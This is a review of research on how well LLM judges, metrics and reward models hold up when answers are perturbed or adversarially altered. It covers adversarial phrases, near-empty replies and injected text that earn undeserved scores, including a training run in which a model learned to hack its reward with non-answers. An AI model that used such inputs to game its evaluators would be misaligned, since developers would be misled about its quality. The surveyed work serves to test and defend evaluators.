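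*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses one summary to illustrate both when a score should change and when it should not. ("NLG" is natural language generation.) In the summary, Josh wants a tablet but cannot decide on a brand. Brian tells him that other brands are better than Apple and that a Samsung would be cheaper, and Josh will call him after work. The researchers altered the summary in 18 ways, each aimed at one aspect of quality. Misspellings such as "wantts" and "cheapr" should lower the score for grammaticality but not the score for non-contradiction, because the summary still agrees with the conversation. If the summary is changed to say that Brian recommends Apple, the non-contradiction score should fall but the grammaticality score should not. Deleting the last sentence should lower only the score for informativeness and the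 broader scores that include it.

### Checklists and a pass rule

Researchers first used such tests on metrics. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) wrote 34 templates for altering text and applied them to 25 metrics. The templates cover 18 criteria in six tasks, including translation, dialogue and image captioning. One template negates a sentence, and another shuffles its words. A few make harmless changes, such as writing "2 hours" as "two hours".

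Fifteen annotators rated how much each kind of alteration should cost, from 0 to 10. The team converted these penalties and the metrics' scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated

s = (h(p′) − h(p)) − (f(p′) − f(p)),

where p is the original text, p′ the altered one, h the human score and f the metric's score. Suppose that negating a forecast of rain lowers the human score from 1 to 0.2 and the metric's from 0.95 to 0.90. Then s = −0.8 − (−0.05) = −0.75, so the metric reacted far too little.

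BERTScore, BLEURT and the similar metric MoverScore were among the best by correlation with human scores, but in translation their scores changed far too little in response to negations, antonyms, and changed names or numbers. In dialogue, no metric's score changed as it should when a generic reply, such as a request to repeat the question, replaced a real answer. Weaknesses also varied by metric. For example, BERTScore, unlike BLEURT and MoverScore, did not penalise shuffled words.

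The formula has a drawback, since a metric that scores nearly every text between 0.8 and 1 cannot fall by 0.8, however well it ranks texts. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, used a rule that depends only on the order of the scores. They recorded a metric's average score for human-written texts, which they assumed to be good. They then damaged the texts, without changing the sources or references, and scored them again. The metric failed if the damaged set did not have a lower average score. If the amount of damage could vary, the score also had to keep falling as the damage increased.

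### Blind spots and their causes

Most metrics passed most of these tests, and He and colleagues looked for the cause of the failures. One failure concerned MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. They replaced ten consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) with random ones in paragraphs of about 256 tokens. MAUVE's score fell by 99.4 per cent when the random tokens were at the end, 6.5 per cent when they were in the middle, and only 1.3 per cent when they were at the start. MAUVE would pass even the last of these tests under the pass rule, because its score fell from 0.961 to 0.949, but that drop is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

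MAUVE represents each text by the vector that a language model, by default GPT-2, computes at the final token. He and colleagues found that GPT-2 relies mostly on the tokens just before the current position, so the final vector contains little information about the text's opening. RoBERTa draws on particular tokens throughout the text, and with its vectors the same damage lowered the score by 90 to 96 per cent wherever it occurred.

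Despite this blind spot, MAUVE with GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.952 with people's ranking of text generators by how human their writing seemed. A poor generator presumably makes mistakes throughout a text, including near the end, so the metric can rank generators well without detecting mistakes in the openings. It would be a bad choice for detecting a fault that occurs only in first sentences, and the correlation doesn't show this.

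Truncation was a more common problem. Versions of BERTScore, BARTScore, COMET, UniEval and several other metrics failed to penalise texts with the end cut off. BERTScore has a precision, which measures how well the summary's words match the reference, and a recall, which measures how well the summary covers the reference. The f-measure combines them:

F = 2PR / (P + R).

Whether a metric passes the truncation test depends partly on the texts used. Cutting the end off a news summary lowered recall but raised precision. He et al. suggest that precision rose because different summaries of one article resemble each other more at the beginning than at the end, so what remains matches the reference better. The two changes can cancel out in the F score. For example, if precision rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while recall falls from 0.60 to 0.53, F stays at 0.60. On WMT's single sentences, every metric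 passed, probably because the two human translations of each sentence were nearly identical, so any missing words stood out.

When He et al. replaced each summary with a fixed text that answers "Yes" and declares itself coherent, consistent and relevant, UniEval's overall score rose from 0.864 to 0.905. UniEval bases its score on the probability of the word "Yes", and He et al. suspect that the underlying language model tends to continue a text in agreement with what came just before. Removing the remark about relevance lowered the relevance score from 0.900 to 0.814, which fits this explanation, although merely repeating "Yes" gave an overall score of only 0.729. UniEval's negative training examples were all damaged summaries, so it had probably never been trained to reject text that wasn't a summary. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference, correctly scored the fixed text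 lower, at 0.126 compared with 0.286 for real summaries. Reward models can also give high scores to answers without content.

Another test used the unchanged source text as the output. COMET-QE scored untranslated German at 0.126 and a human translation into English at 0.114, because it does not check which language the output is in. UniEval also scored a copied article higher than a summary, at 0.920 to 0.864. That is less clearly an error, since a copy is coherent and consistent with the article, but it isn't a summary, and UniEval has no question about length.

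BLEU passed every translation test, although it correlates less well with human scores than the newer metrics do. He and colleagues therefore treat their tests as a supplement to measuring that correlation, and suggest combining metrics that miss different errors.

### Prompted judges and damaged answers

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to language models used as judges. Like the 2021 checklists, it came from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo answer 500 prompts, some of them from LLMBar, and then damage its own answers in specified ways, such as changing a date or skipping part of the instruction. Annotators checked each damaged answer and kept it only if it deserved a lower score. The collection has 2,400 altered answers in 22 categories, including 516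 with harmless changes, mostly paraphrases.

The table shows the percentage of damaged answers that a judge failed to penalise, by type of prompt, and the percentage of harmless changes that it correctly left alone. For the judges with a reference answer, "failed to penalise" means the damaged answer got full marks, and the last column gives the percentage of harmless changes that got full marks.

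| Judge and set-up | Long-form writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless changes left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, score with explanation | 57 | 54 | 57 | 25 | 71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with rubric | 85 | 73 | 80 | 33 | 96 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, pairwise with rules for the aspect | 64 | 42 | 61 | 32 | 72 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with reference answer | 26 | 11 | 49 | 4 | 63 |
| Llama 3 70B, with reference answer | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 13 |

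Doddapaneni and colleagues report that judges missed more than half of the damage on average, and that a plain prompt worked better than a detailed rubric for scoring single answers. The second conclusion is doubtful, because the plain prompt also led to more score changes when the edit was harmless. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo penalised 46 per cent of the factual errors but also changed its score for 29 per cent of the harmless edits, a gap of 17 points. With the rubric, the figures were 27 and 4 per cent, a gap of 23 points. The rubric also gave a wider gap for instructions and reasoning, but not for long-form writing. The rubric prompt used a scale of only 1 to 3, on which scores seldom change for any reason. Extending the scale to 5 helped slightly.

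Llama 3 appears nearly perfect at detecting damaged answers because it rarely gave any answer full marks. It gave full marks to only 13 per cent of the answers with harmless changes.

A reference answer also helps less than it seems to. In these tests, the reference was the undamaged version of the same answer, so the judge only had to find the difference between two nearly identical texts. A real answer usually differs from the reference in wording and structure even when both are right.

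Some judges described the error in their explanation but did not lower the score. GPT-3.5 searched the explanations for such cases and found only a few, so when the score did not drop, the judge had usually missed the error.

### Confusing one aspect with another

Checklists of this kind test whether a score falls, but a judge asked about one aspect may lower its score because of a flaw in another. Hu and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5's scores for different aspects of a summary resembled each other much more than human scores did. To find out why, they applied their 18 alterations to 1,000 texts from summarisation, paraphrasing and table-to-text generation, and asked judges to score each aspect separately. They recruited 40 annotators to check which aspects each alteration should affect. Annotators given detailed definitions agreed with the researchers' expectations in 94.4 per cent of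 cases.

The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average score fell, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Alteration | Grammaticality | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt words | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sentence deleted | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |

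Reordering or removing sentences hardly changed GPT-3.5's scores, even when it was asked about coherence or informativeness. It failed to detect a missing last sentence, much as BERTScore had failed to detect truncation, but the cause must be different because GPT-3.5 did not compare words with a reference.

The evaluator overreacted to contradictions. A false but well-formed sentence lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points. Misspellings lowered the non-contradiction score by 1.22. Misspelt text may be harder to follow, so a small drop in the coherence score is defensible, but whether a sentence reports Brian's opinion of Apple correctly has no bearing on its grammar. A developer who saw the low grammaticality score might try to fix the system's grammar when the problem was factual errors.

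More detailed definitions barely changed the pattern, and it persisted when Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 no criterion. They infer that the model has a default way of judging, sensitive to grammar and contradiction, that influences its evaluation whatever it is asked to assess. Telling it to use only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Having it list the relevant problems first, or check its own evaluation afterwards, did not fix this either. GPT-4 detected the intended damage better than GPT-3.5 but was worse at keeping its scores for unrelated aspects unchanged. Prometheus did worst on both, although its developers had trained it to follow custom rubrics.

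### Accuracy and steadiness in newer judges

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) extends perturbation tests to the judge's instructions. The tool can alter the prompt, the rubric, the user's request or the answer. One model generates the changes and another checks them. The judge also scores each unaltered item several times, so the tester can separate the effect of a change from random variation in its scores.

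The tool applies damage only when the judge scores single answers. In a pairwise test, damaging the better answer might not reverse the verdict, because that answer may still be better than the other. The tester also leaves out answers that already have the lowest score, since their scores cannot fall further.

The table gives percentages for three judges on changes that Kimi K3 generated. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, and a one-point difference counts as no change. In Search Arena, the judges compare pairs of answers, and in GSM8K they decide whether a solution to a mathematics problem is right.

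| Test | Judge | Accuracy | Changed on repetition | Changed after irrelevant edits | Damage detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.0 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 68.9 |
| MT-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.6 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 65.4 |
| MT-Bench | Gemma 3 4B | 49.6 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 53.0 |
| Search Arena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.1 | 2.6 | 8.1 | – |
| Search Arena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.0 | 5.2 | 10.5 | – |
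| Search Arena | Gemma 3 4B | 53.3 | 0.4 | 13.8 | – |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 67.6 |
| GSM8K | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 54.9 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 4B | 90.8 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

The more accurate judges detected more damage, but they weren't always steadier. On MT-Bench, DeepSeek was the most accurate judge, but its scores were also the most affected by irrelevant edits. Reordering the rubric changed 15.9 per cent of its scores, including one that fell from 9.5 to 2.0. GPT-4 had a similar combination of strength and weakness in the aspect tests. On the other two collections, DeepSeek was both the most accurate judge and the steadiest.

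Altering a question tests an evaluator's consistency better than repeating it does. On Search Arena, Gemma changed its verdict in 0.4 per cent of repetitions but in 13.8 per cent of cases after an irrelevant edit.

On GSM8K, a judge can be accurate on the original solutions and still miss most of the damage. Gemma judged 90.8 per cent of the originals correctly but detected only 9.2 per cent of the damage. The yes-or-no format may be part of the reason, since a flaw that would lower an MT-Bench score by a point or two registers here only if it changes the verdict from "correct" to "incorrect". The detection rate also depends on which model generates the changes. When Qwen3.8-Max generated them instead, DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 67.6 to 48.6 per cent. Across all judges, replacing the generator shifted detection by 7.5 points on average, but the rate of change after irrelevant edits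 by only 0.5.

### Spelling noise and measured bias

Even a small rate of unwanted changes can distort a study if most of them go in the same direction. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on judges that measure social bias. Each of its 3,822 items describes a situation involving two named people and asks a loaded question, such as which of them lacked stamina. A language model answered each question, and the judge decided whether the answer pointed to one person, which counts as biased, or to neither.

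The researchers then introduced typing errors or informal spelling, or removed punctuation, and compared each judge's verdict with its verdict on the clean text. The table shows the results with typing errors in about 30 per cent of the words, the setting the researchers consider closest to real messages.

| Judge | Verdicts changed | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
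| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |

For Llama, the typing errors raised the share of answers judged biased from about 45 to 51 per cent, although the content of the answers had not changed. For GPT-5.4, the net change was less than 0.2 percentage points.

Ryu and colleagues explain that a judge must take in the whole answer to reach a neutral verdict, while a single surviving fragment can suggest one of the people. They compare the two kinds of change with an even split, but this baseline is too strict on the judges. Two of the three options count as biased, and slightly more than half of the clean verdicts were neutral, so a judge that picked at random would turn about 2.5 neutral verdicts into biased ones for every biased verdict it made neutral. Gemma's ratio of 3.4 is not far from that. The ratios of 120 for Llama and 5.6 for Qwen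 clearly exceed it, so for these two judges the noise did more than add random mistakes.

The noise also corrupted the names, so a judge may instead have matched a misspelt name to the wrong option without reasoning about stereotypes. Tests with neutral labels in place of names would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers did not run them.

### Judges without the source document

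A judge may also miss an error because it lacks the information needed to find it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, left the text unchanged and varied what the judge could read alongside it. In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieves three passages and replies that the passages do not give enough information, although one of them gives a price per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts, but the same judge identified the error when it was also given the passages.

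The clearest figures come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have checked against source documents. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it does not flag. Chance is 0.5. The best of three judges scored 0.587 without the source document, while the worst scored 0.775 with it. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing document, even though the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

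Not all additional material helped. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary alongside the source article removed 82 per cent of the precision gained from the article, although a reference did help on questions with a single answer. An article can have many good summaries, and a judge that compares two of them may treat every difference as an error. A plausible but wrong document raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. Giving the judge only the most relevant 11 per cent of the source preserved 98 per cent of the share of errors it found with the whole source.

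The team derived its predictions from a theory of control systems and recorded them before running the experiments. Only 32 of the 81 testable claims it then checked met their numerical targets. The evidence for the value of the source is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the theory.

These results affect how to read other perturbation tests. A judge may miss a changed date because it checks poorly, or because it has neither learned the right date nor been given a document that contains it. Running the test with and without the source document separates the two cases.

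### Fine-tuned judges and a moved cue

Perturbation can also reveal shortcuts that score well on an ordinary held-out test. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines judges that read the log of an AI agent's run and name the step that caused the failure. One benchmark, Who&When Pro, creates such failures by inserting an error at a chosen step and letting the agent continue. In the logs of an agent that plays text games, the steps after the inserted error contain no written reasoning. Always picking the last step with reasoning, regardless of its content, therefore gives the right answer in 310 of 311 runs.

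Xu and Gao fine-tuned two open models on the benchmark's labels and tested them on runs from other tasks. These judges scored 99.7 to 100 per cent, compared with 58.8 for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. Xu and Gao then filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning about the task, leaving the error where it was. The accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter judge fell by 98 to 99 points, and that of the 8-billion-parameter judge by 31 to 36. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, neither of them fine-tuned, lost 4 and 9 points.

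Before fine-tuning, the same 8-billion-parameter model lost only 4.5 points when the text was added, so most of its later loss came from what it had learned from the labels, not from the added text making the task harder. The fine-tuned judges rarely moved their answer to the step that was now the last one with reasoning, and mostly named other steps after the error. A tester who checked only whether their answers followed the cue would therefore have missed how much they depended on it. Testing on new tasks had not exposed the shortcut either, because the new runs came from the same procedure and contained the same cue.

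### Artificial errors, uncertain labels and steady mistakes

The inserted errors in that benchmark also illustrate a general weakness of perturbation tests, which is that they can rank evaluators differently from natural errors. Xu and Gao studied a second collection, AFTraj, which mixes inserted errors with failures that agents produced on their own. A simple classifier that counts the words of one turn at a time was right on 65.7 per cent of the inserted errors but only 20.0 per cent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1 per cent of the inserted errors and 54.5 per cent of the natural ones. A test made only of inserted errors would therefore rank the word counter above GPT-4.1, even though it does far worse on natural errors.

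Some of this difference may come from the subject matter, since all the coding failures were inserted. But in a further experiment on a single domain, the words of a turn still helped to locate inserted errors and gave no advantage on natural ones. Inserting errors evidently leaves traces in the wording. An evaluator trained on artificially damaged text, as UniEval was, could learn those traces and do well on a test made the same way without recognising the mistakes that real systems make. He et al. acknowledge that their synthetic errors do not cover real ones well.

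The test also depends on the alteration having its intended effect. Language models now write most alterations, and they make mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes described an error that it had not put into the answer, so Doddapaneni and colleagues had people check every damaged answer. Hassell and colleagues use another model for this check, which is cheaper but may introduce errors of its own. Ryu and colleagues relied on rules that do not add, remove or reorder content words, and did not ask people whether the noisy answers still meant the same thing. If an "irrelevant" change alters the meaning, a judge that rightly changes its verdict will look unstable.

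A judge can be consistently wrong. Gemma 3 4B was the steadiest judge on MT-Bench by both measures, but also the least accurate. A judge with a fixed preference for long answers would keep it when the spelling, rubric order or prompt wording changed, and a test without human labels or known right answers would show only that its verdicts had not changed.

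## Adversarial inputs: undeserved scores and defences against them

In a perturbation test, the tester chooses the changes in advance and usually reports an average over many texts. An adversarial test looks for the worst case. Let f(x) be the evaluator's score for a text x, and let Δ be a set of changes δ that do not make the text any better. The tester wants to find the largest undeserved gain,

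max f(δ(x)) − f(x), taken over all δ in Δ.

If 99 of 100 such changes don't affect the score and one raises it from 2 to 5, the average gain is only 0.03 points, but anyone who knows that one change can get a 5 every time. The self-praising text that outscored real summaries under UniEval was a change of this kind.

Failing to find an adversarial input does not prove that an evaluator is safe, because a longer or better-informed search might find one. Adversarial tests therefore give only a lower bound on how badly an evaluator can fail. Attack success rates from different studies are also rarely comparable, because some studies count any undeserved rise in score as a success, while others count only a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts or prefers to a better one.

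### Short phrases that raise any score

In an early test of this kind on prompted judges, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a short phrase that would raise the score of any text it followed. They searched on FlanT5-xl, an open model with 3 billion parameters, using only 40 summaries from SummEval or 24 replies from Topical-Chat. They ran separate searches for scoring single texts and for comparing two. The table gives FlanT5-xl's average score (from 1 to 5) with four-word phrases, and the average probability (in per cent) that it prefers the text to another.

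| Text and quality judged | Score before | Score after | Preferred before | Preferred after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 | 4.74 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 | 4.35 | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| Dialogue, overall | 2.93 | 4.63 | 50.0 | 53.9 |
| Dialogue, continuity | 3.02 | 4.32 | 50.0 | 54.1 |

The adversarial phrase raised scores for single texts close to the maximum but barely changed the results of comparisons. Raina and colleagues explain that comparisons are harder to manipulate because the phrase has to work against every rival text. A difference in accuracy cannot fully explain the gap. On dialogue, the two formats agreed with human ratings of overall quality about equally well (Spearman correlations of 0.39 for comparisons and 0.36 for single scores), yet single scores were far more vulnerable to the phrase.

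The attacker did not need access to the judge, because phrases found using FlanT5-xl also raised the single-text scores that Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5 gave. The effect was strong for the continuity of dialogue and mixed for summaries. Raina and colleagues did not test whether phrases found for pairwise comparison also transferred.

As a defence they tried perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, because the phrases read unnaturally. The best F1 for detecting altered texts ranged from 0.70 to 0.82. Half of the texts in this test were altered, so flagging every text would have scored 0.67, only slightly below the weakest results.

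### Near-empty answers marked as correct

The judges in those tests had no reference answer, but a judge can also be fooled when it has one and only needs to compare. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that they discovered this when a training run collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions and rewarded it whenever Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, decided that its answer matched the reference. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, the trained model replied with the same short opening phrase 94 per cent of the time and solved none of them, but the judge accepted about 90 per cent of its replies.

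Zhao and colleagues then tested ten near-empty replies on a range of judges. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were generic phrases, in four languages, that announce a solution. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The questions came from five benchmarks: a multi-subject set, the open questions of NaturalReasoning, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH, and AIME (olympiad-style mathematics). The table gives the false positive rate, in per cent, averaged over the ten replies. The last column gives the highest rate for any one reply on any benchmark.

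| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |

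Claude 4 accepted only 0.7 per cent of the empty replies on the multi-subject set, but 28.2 per cent on AIME, about eight times as many as GPT-4o. Even the averages understate how vulnerable the judges are, because an attacker would use only the reply that works best.

These judges agreed closely with people on real answers, with a kappa of 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.90 for GPT-4o, so a test of ordinary accuracy would not have revealed their vulnerability to adversarial inputs.

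### Why a judge with the right answer accepts an empty reply

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models sometimes solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the reply. If the question is 7 × 8 and the reference is 56, such a judge computes 56, matches it to the reference and marks any reply correct. The researchers had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this.

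As a partial check, they left the question out of the prompt, leaving the judge only the reply and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6 per cent to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0 to zero on AIME and from 78.7 to 2.8 on MATH. These results fit the explanation well, but on NaturalReasoning the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1, so something else must lead the judge to accept empty replies there. Leaving out the question is therefore a promising defence in mathematics, but it is less suitable for open questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same.

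Step-by-step reasoning and voting did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues had each judge reason its way to a verdict five times and took the majority verdict. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 51.4 to 5.3 per cent on the multi-subject set, but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 12.8 to 87.6 per cent on GSM8K. An instruction to think step by step may encourage a judge to solve the question, which would explain the rise. Voting cannot correct an error that a judge makes most of the time. If a judge accepts an empty reply with a probability of 0.8 in each of five independent verdicts, the majority verdict accepts it with a probability of 0.94.

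Larger models were not reliably harder to fool either. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the smallest accepted the fewest empty replies, but it agreed poorly with people on real answers (kappa 0.10). False positives rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, were low at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend medium-sized judges. This pattern comes from one family of models, though. LLaMA3's 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions were almost equally easy to fool, with overall false-positive rates of 76.9 and 80.6 per cent.

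### Training a judge on truncated answers

To make a judge more robust, Zhao and colleagues added examples of non-answers to its training data. They started with 160,000 existing examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a yes-or-no label from Qwen2.5-72B. They sampled 20,000 of the questions and had GPT-4o mini answer them step by step. They kept only the first sentence of each answer, which typically restates the task without solving any of it, and labelled it as a wrong answer. None of the ten test replies was among these added examples. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and a 32-billion-parameter model on all 180,000 examples.

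| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst case | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the 160,000 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on all 180,000 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on all 180,000 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.87 |

The defended 7-billion-parameter judge accepted almost no empty replies and still agreed with people at a kappa of 0.90, so it had not simply learned to reject everything. Most of the improvement came from training on the original 160,000 examples with a different prompt, which cut the acceptance rate for empty replies from 12.6 to 1.1 per cent. This is surprising, because the labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which itself accepted two thirds of the empty replies. Adding truncated answers to the training data helped most on NaturalReasoning, where the average acceptance rate fell from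 5.2 to 0.7 per cent.

Whether the defence covers other kinds of input is less certain. The added examples were all opening sentences, and so were six of the ten test replies. The other four were blanks or punctuation, and the judge rejected nearly all of these too, so some of the benefit carried over. But every test reply lacked an answer, and Zhao and colleagues did not test the judge on complete but wrong solutions or on instructions addressed to it. They leave phrases that tend to come late in a solution, such as claims to have checked the result, to future work. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that newly found inputs still fooled judges trained against earlier ones 8.75 to 31 per cent of the time.

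### Training a reward model on paraphrases

Developers can also train an evaluator to give stable scores, without showing it particular bad inputs. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how unstable leading reward models were. They altered questions and answers from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which of two answers is better. They designed the changes by hand, without searching for any model's weak points, so they expect a targeted attack to do more damage.

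One of the changes showed that evaluators were using answer format as a shortcut. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every right answer presents its result in one format and every wrong answer in another. Swapping the formats lowered accuracy from above 95 per cent to as low as 73 per cent.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with an extra penalty for giving different scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of a standard reward model.

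| Part of RewardBench | Standard, original text | Standard, altered text | With penalty, original text | With penalty, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

On hard chat questions, the penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy caused by altering the text, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. Accuracy on altered text rose by 3.6 points, but slightly more than half of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the original text. On safety questions, the penalised model was less accurate than the standard one even on altered text, so a smaller drop does not always mean a better evaluator.

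The training helped with changes it had not included, such as typing errors and added quotation marks. On hard chat questions, the loss from these changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the loss from paraphrases, which the training had included, hardly changed.

### Judges released in 2026

Not all newer models are safer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested judges on 14 classes of reply that contain no real answer, including stray symbols, gibberish, bare claims of correctness and instructions to the judge. They paired one reply from each class with the reference answers to 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B, from 2026, accepted a single-symbol reply on 84.7 per cent of the problems and accepted almost nothing else. Its average acceptance rate over the 14 classes is about 6 per cent, which would hide a fault that an attacker could use on most problems.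 Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted each reply on at most 1.5 per cent of the problems.

Accuracy on real answers was a poor guide to robustness. One judge with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to check mathematics, was more accurate than the model it came from (0.979 against 0.933) but accepted the single symbol on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the original model. The most robust of the seven main judges was xVerify, which has only half a billion parameters and was fine-tuned to classify answers as right or wrong. It accepted each adversarial reply on at most 0.4 per cent of the problems. Similarly, the small DeBERTa classifier beat four released judges on LLMBar's misleading answers.

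Simple rules can catch the known classes of empty reply. Lyu and colleagues wrote rules that caught all 6,123 such replies in a test collection and flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions. The rules are designed not to flag any reply that contains a final answer or real mathematical work, so they would not catch a persuasive wrong solution.

### How far prompt wording and added defences help

People who submit work to a judge can include text aimed at the judge, such as instructions or a passage that imitates a finished evaluation. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RobustJudge, a test system that compares 15 methods of attack and 8 defences. The attacker starts with a deliberately poor answer and can change only that answer. In pairwise tests, the judge chooses between this answer and a good reference answer.

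The most effective attack combined several kinds of injected text. On translation, it succeeded in 94.6 per cent of tests on single texts and 51.1 per cent of pairwise tests. This looks like further evidence that comparisons are safer, but the two figures measure different things. In a pairwise test, the judge has to make the wrong choice. For a single text, Li and colleagues count a success whenever

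0.1 × (change in the judge's score out of 10) − (change in measured quality)

is above zero, where a separate measure rates quality from 0 to 1. A rise from 2 to 3 is a success by this rule, although the answer still has a very low score. So is an unchanged score if the added text made the answer slightly worse. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.8 per cent of the time, but the average value of the formula was 0.118, which corresponds to little more than one point out of ten. GPT-OSS-120B fared worse on both counts, with 92.1 per cent and 0.256. Neither training as a judge nor stronger reasoning gave consistent protection.

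Error rates under attack also depended on the task. In pairwise tests with three kinds of attack, judges chose wrongly in 74.0 per cent of cases on summaries of code and 69.6 per cent on summaries of text, but only 28 to 31 per cent on reasoning, mathematics and factual knowledge. The rates were probably lower on those tasks because they have clearer standards of correctness. All these figures include any errors the judges would have made without an attack.

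Rewording the judge's prompt had a large but unpredictable effect. The next table gives the percentage of wrong choices on translation under one kind of attack, text that imitates a completed exchange. The first three prompts were already in common use. Li and colleagues developed the fourth by replacing parts of the Arena-Hard prompt and keeping the changes that lowered the error rate.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimised |
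|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 39.2 | 27.5 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.5 | 96.3 | 49.2 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 1.7 |

The Arena-Hard prompt protected Llama completely but gave Mistral almost no protection. Li and colleagues' optimised prompt was the worst of the four for OpenChat, although they write that it consistently outperforms the others. They had tuned it on OpenChat against this same attack, though in only one language pair. A robustness figure therefore applies to a specific combination of judge and prompt, and a developer who changes either has to repeat the test.

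Adding defences forced a trade-off. The table covers seven of the eight defences, again on translation. For the three detectors, the last column is the percentage of honest answers they let through. For the other defences, it measures how little the judge's scores for honest answers changed.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Ordinary judging preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 100 |
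| Splitting words into different pieces | 16.8 | 29.7 |
| Perplexity filter on short passages | 21.7 | 40.0 |
| Perplexity filter on the whole text | 27.7 | 43.3 |
| Language model as detector | 27.3 | 66.7 |
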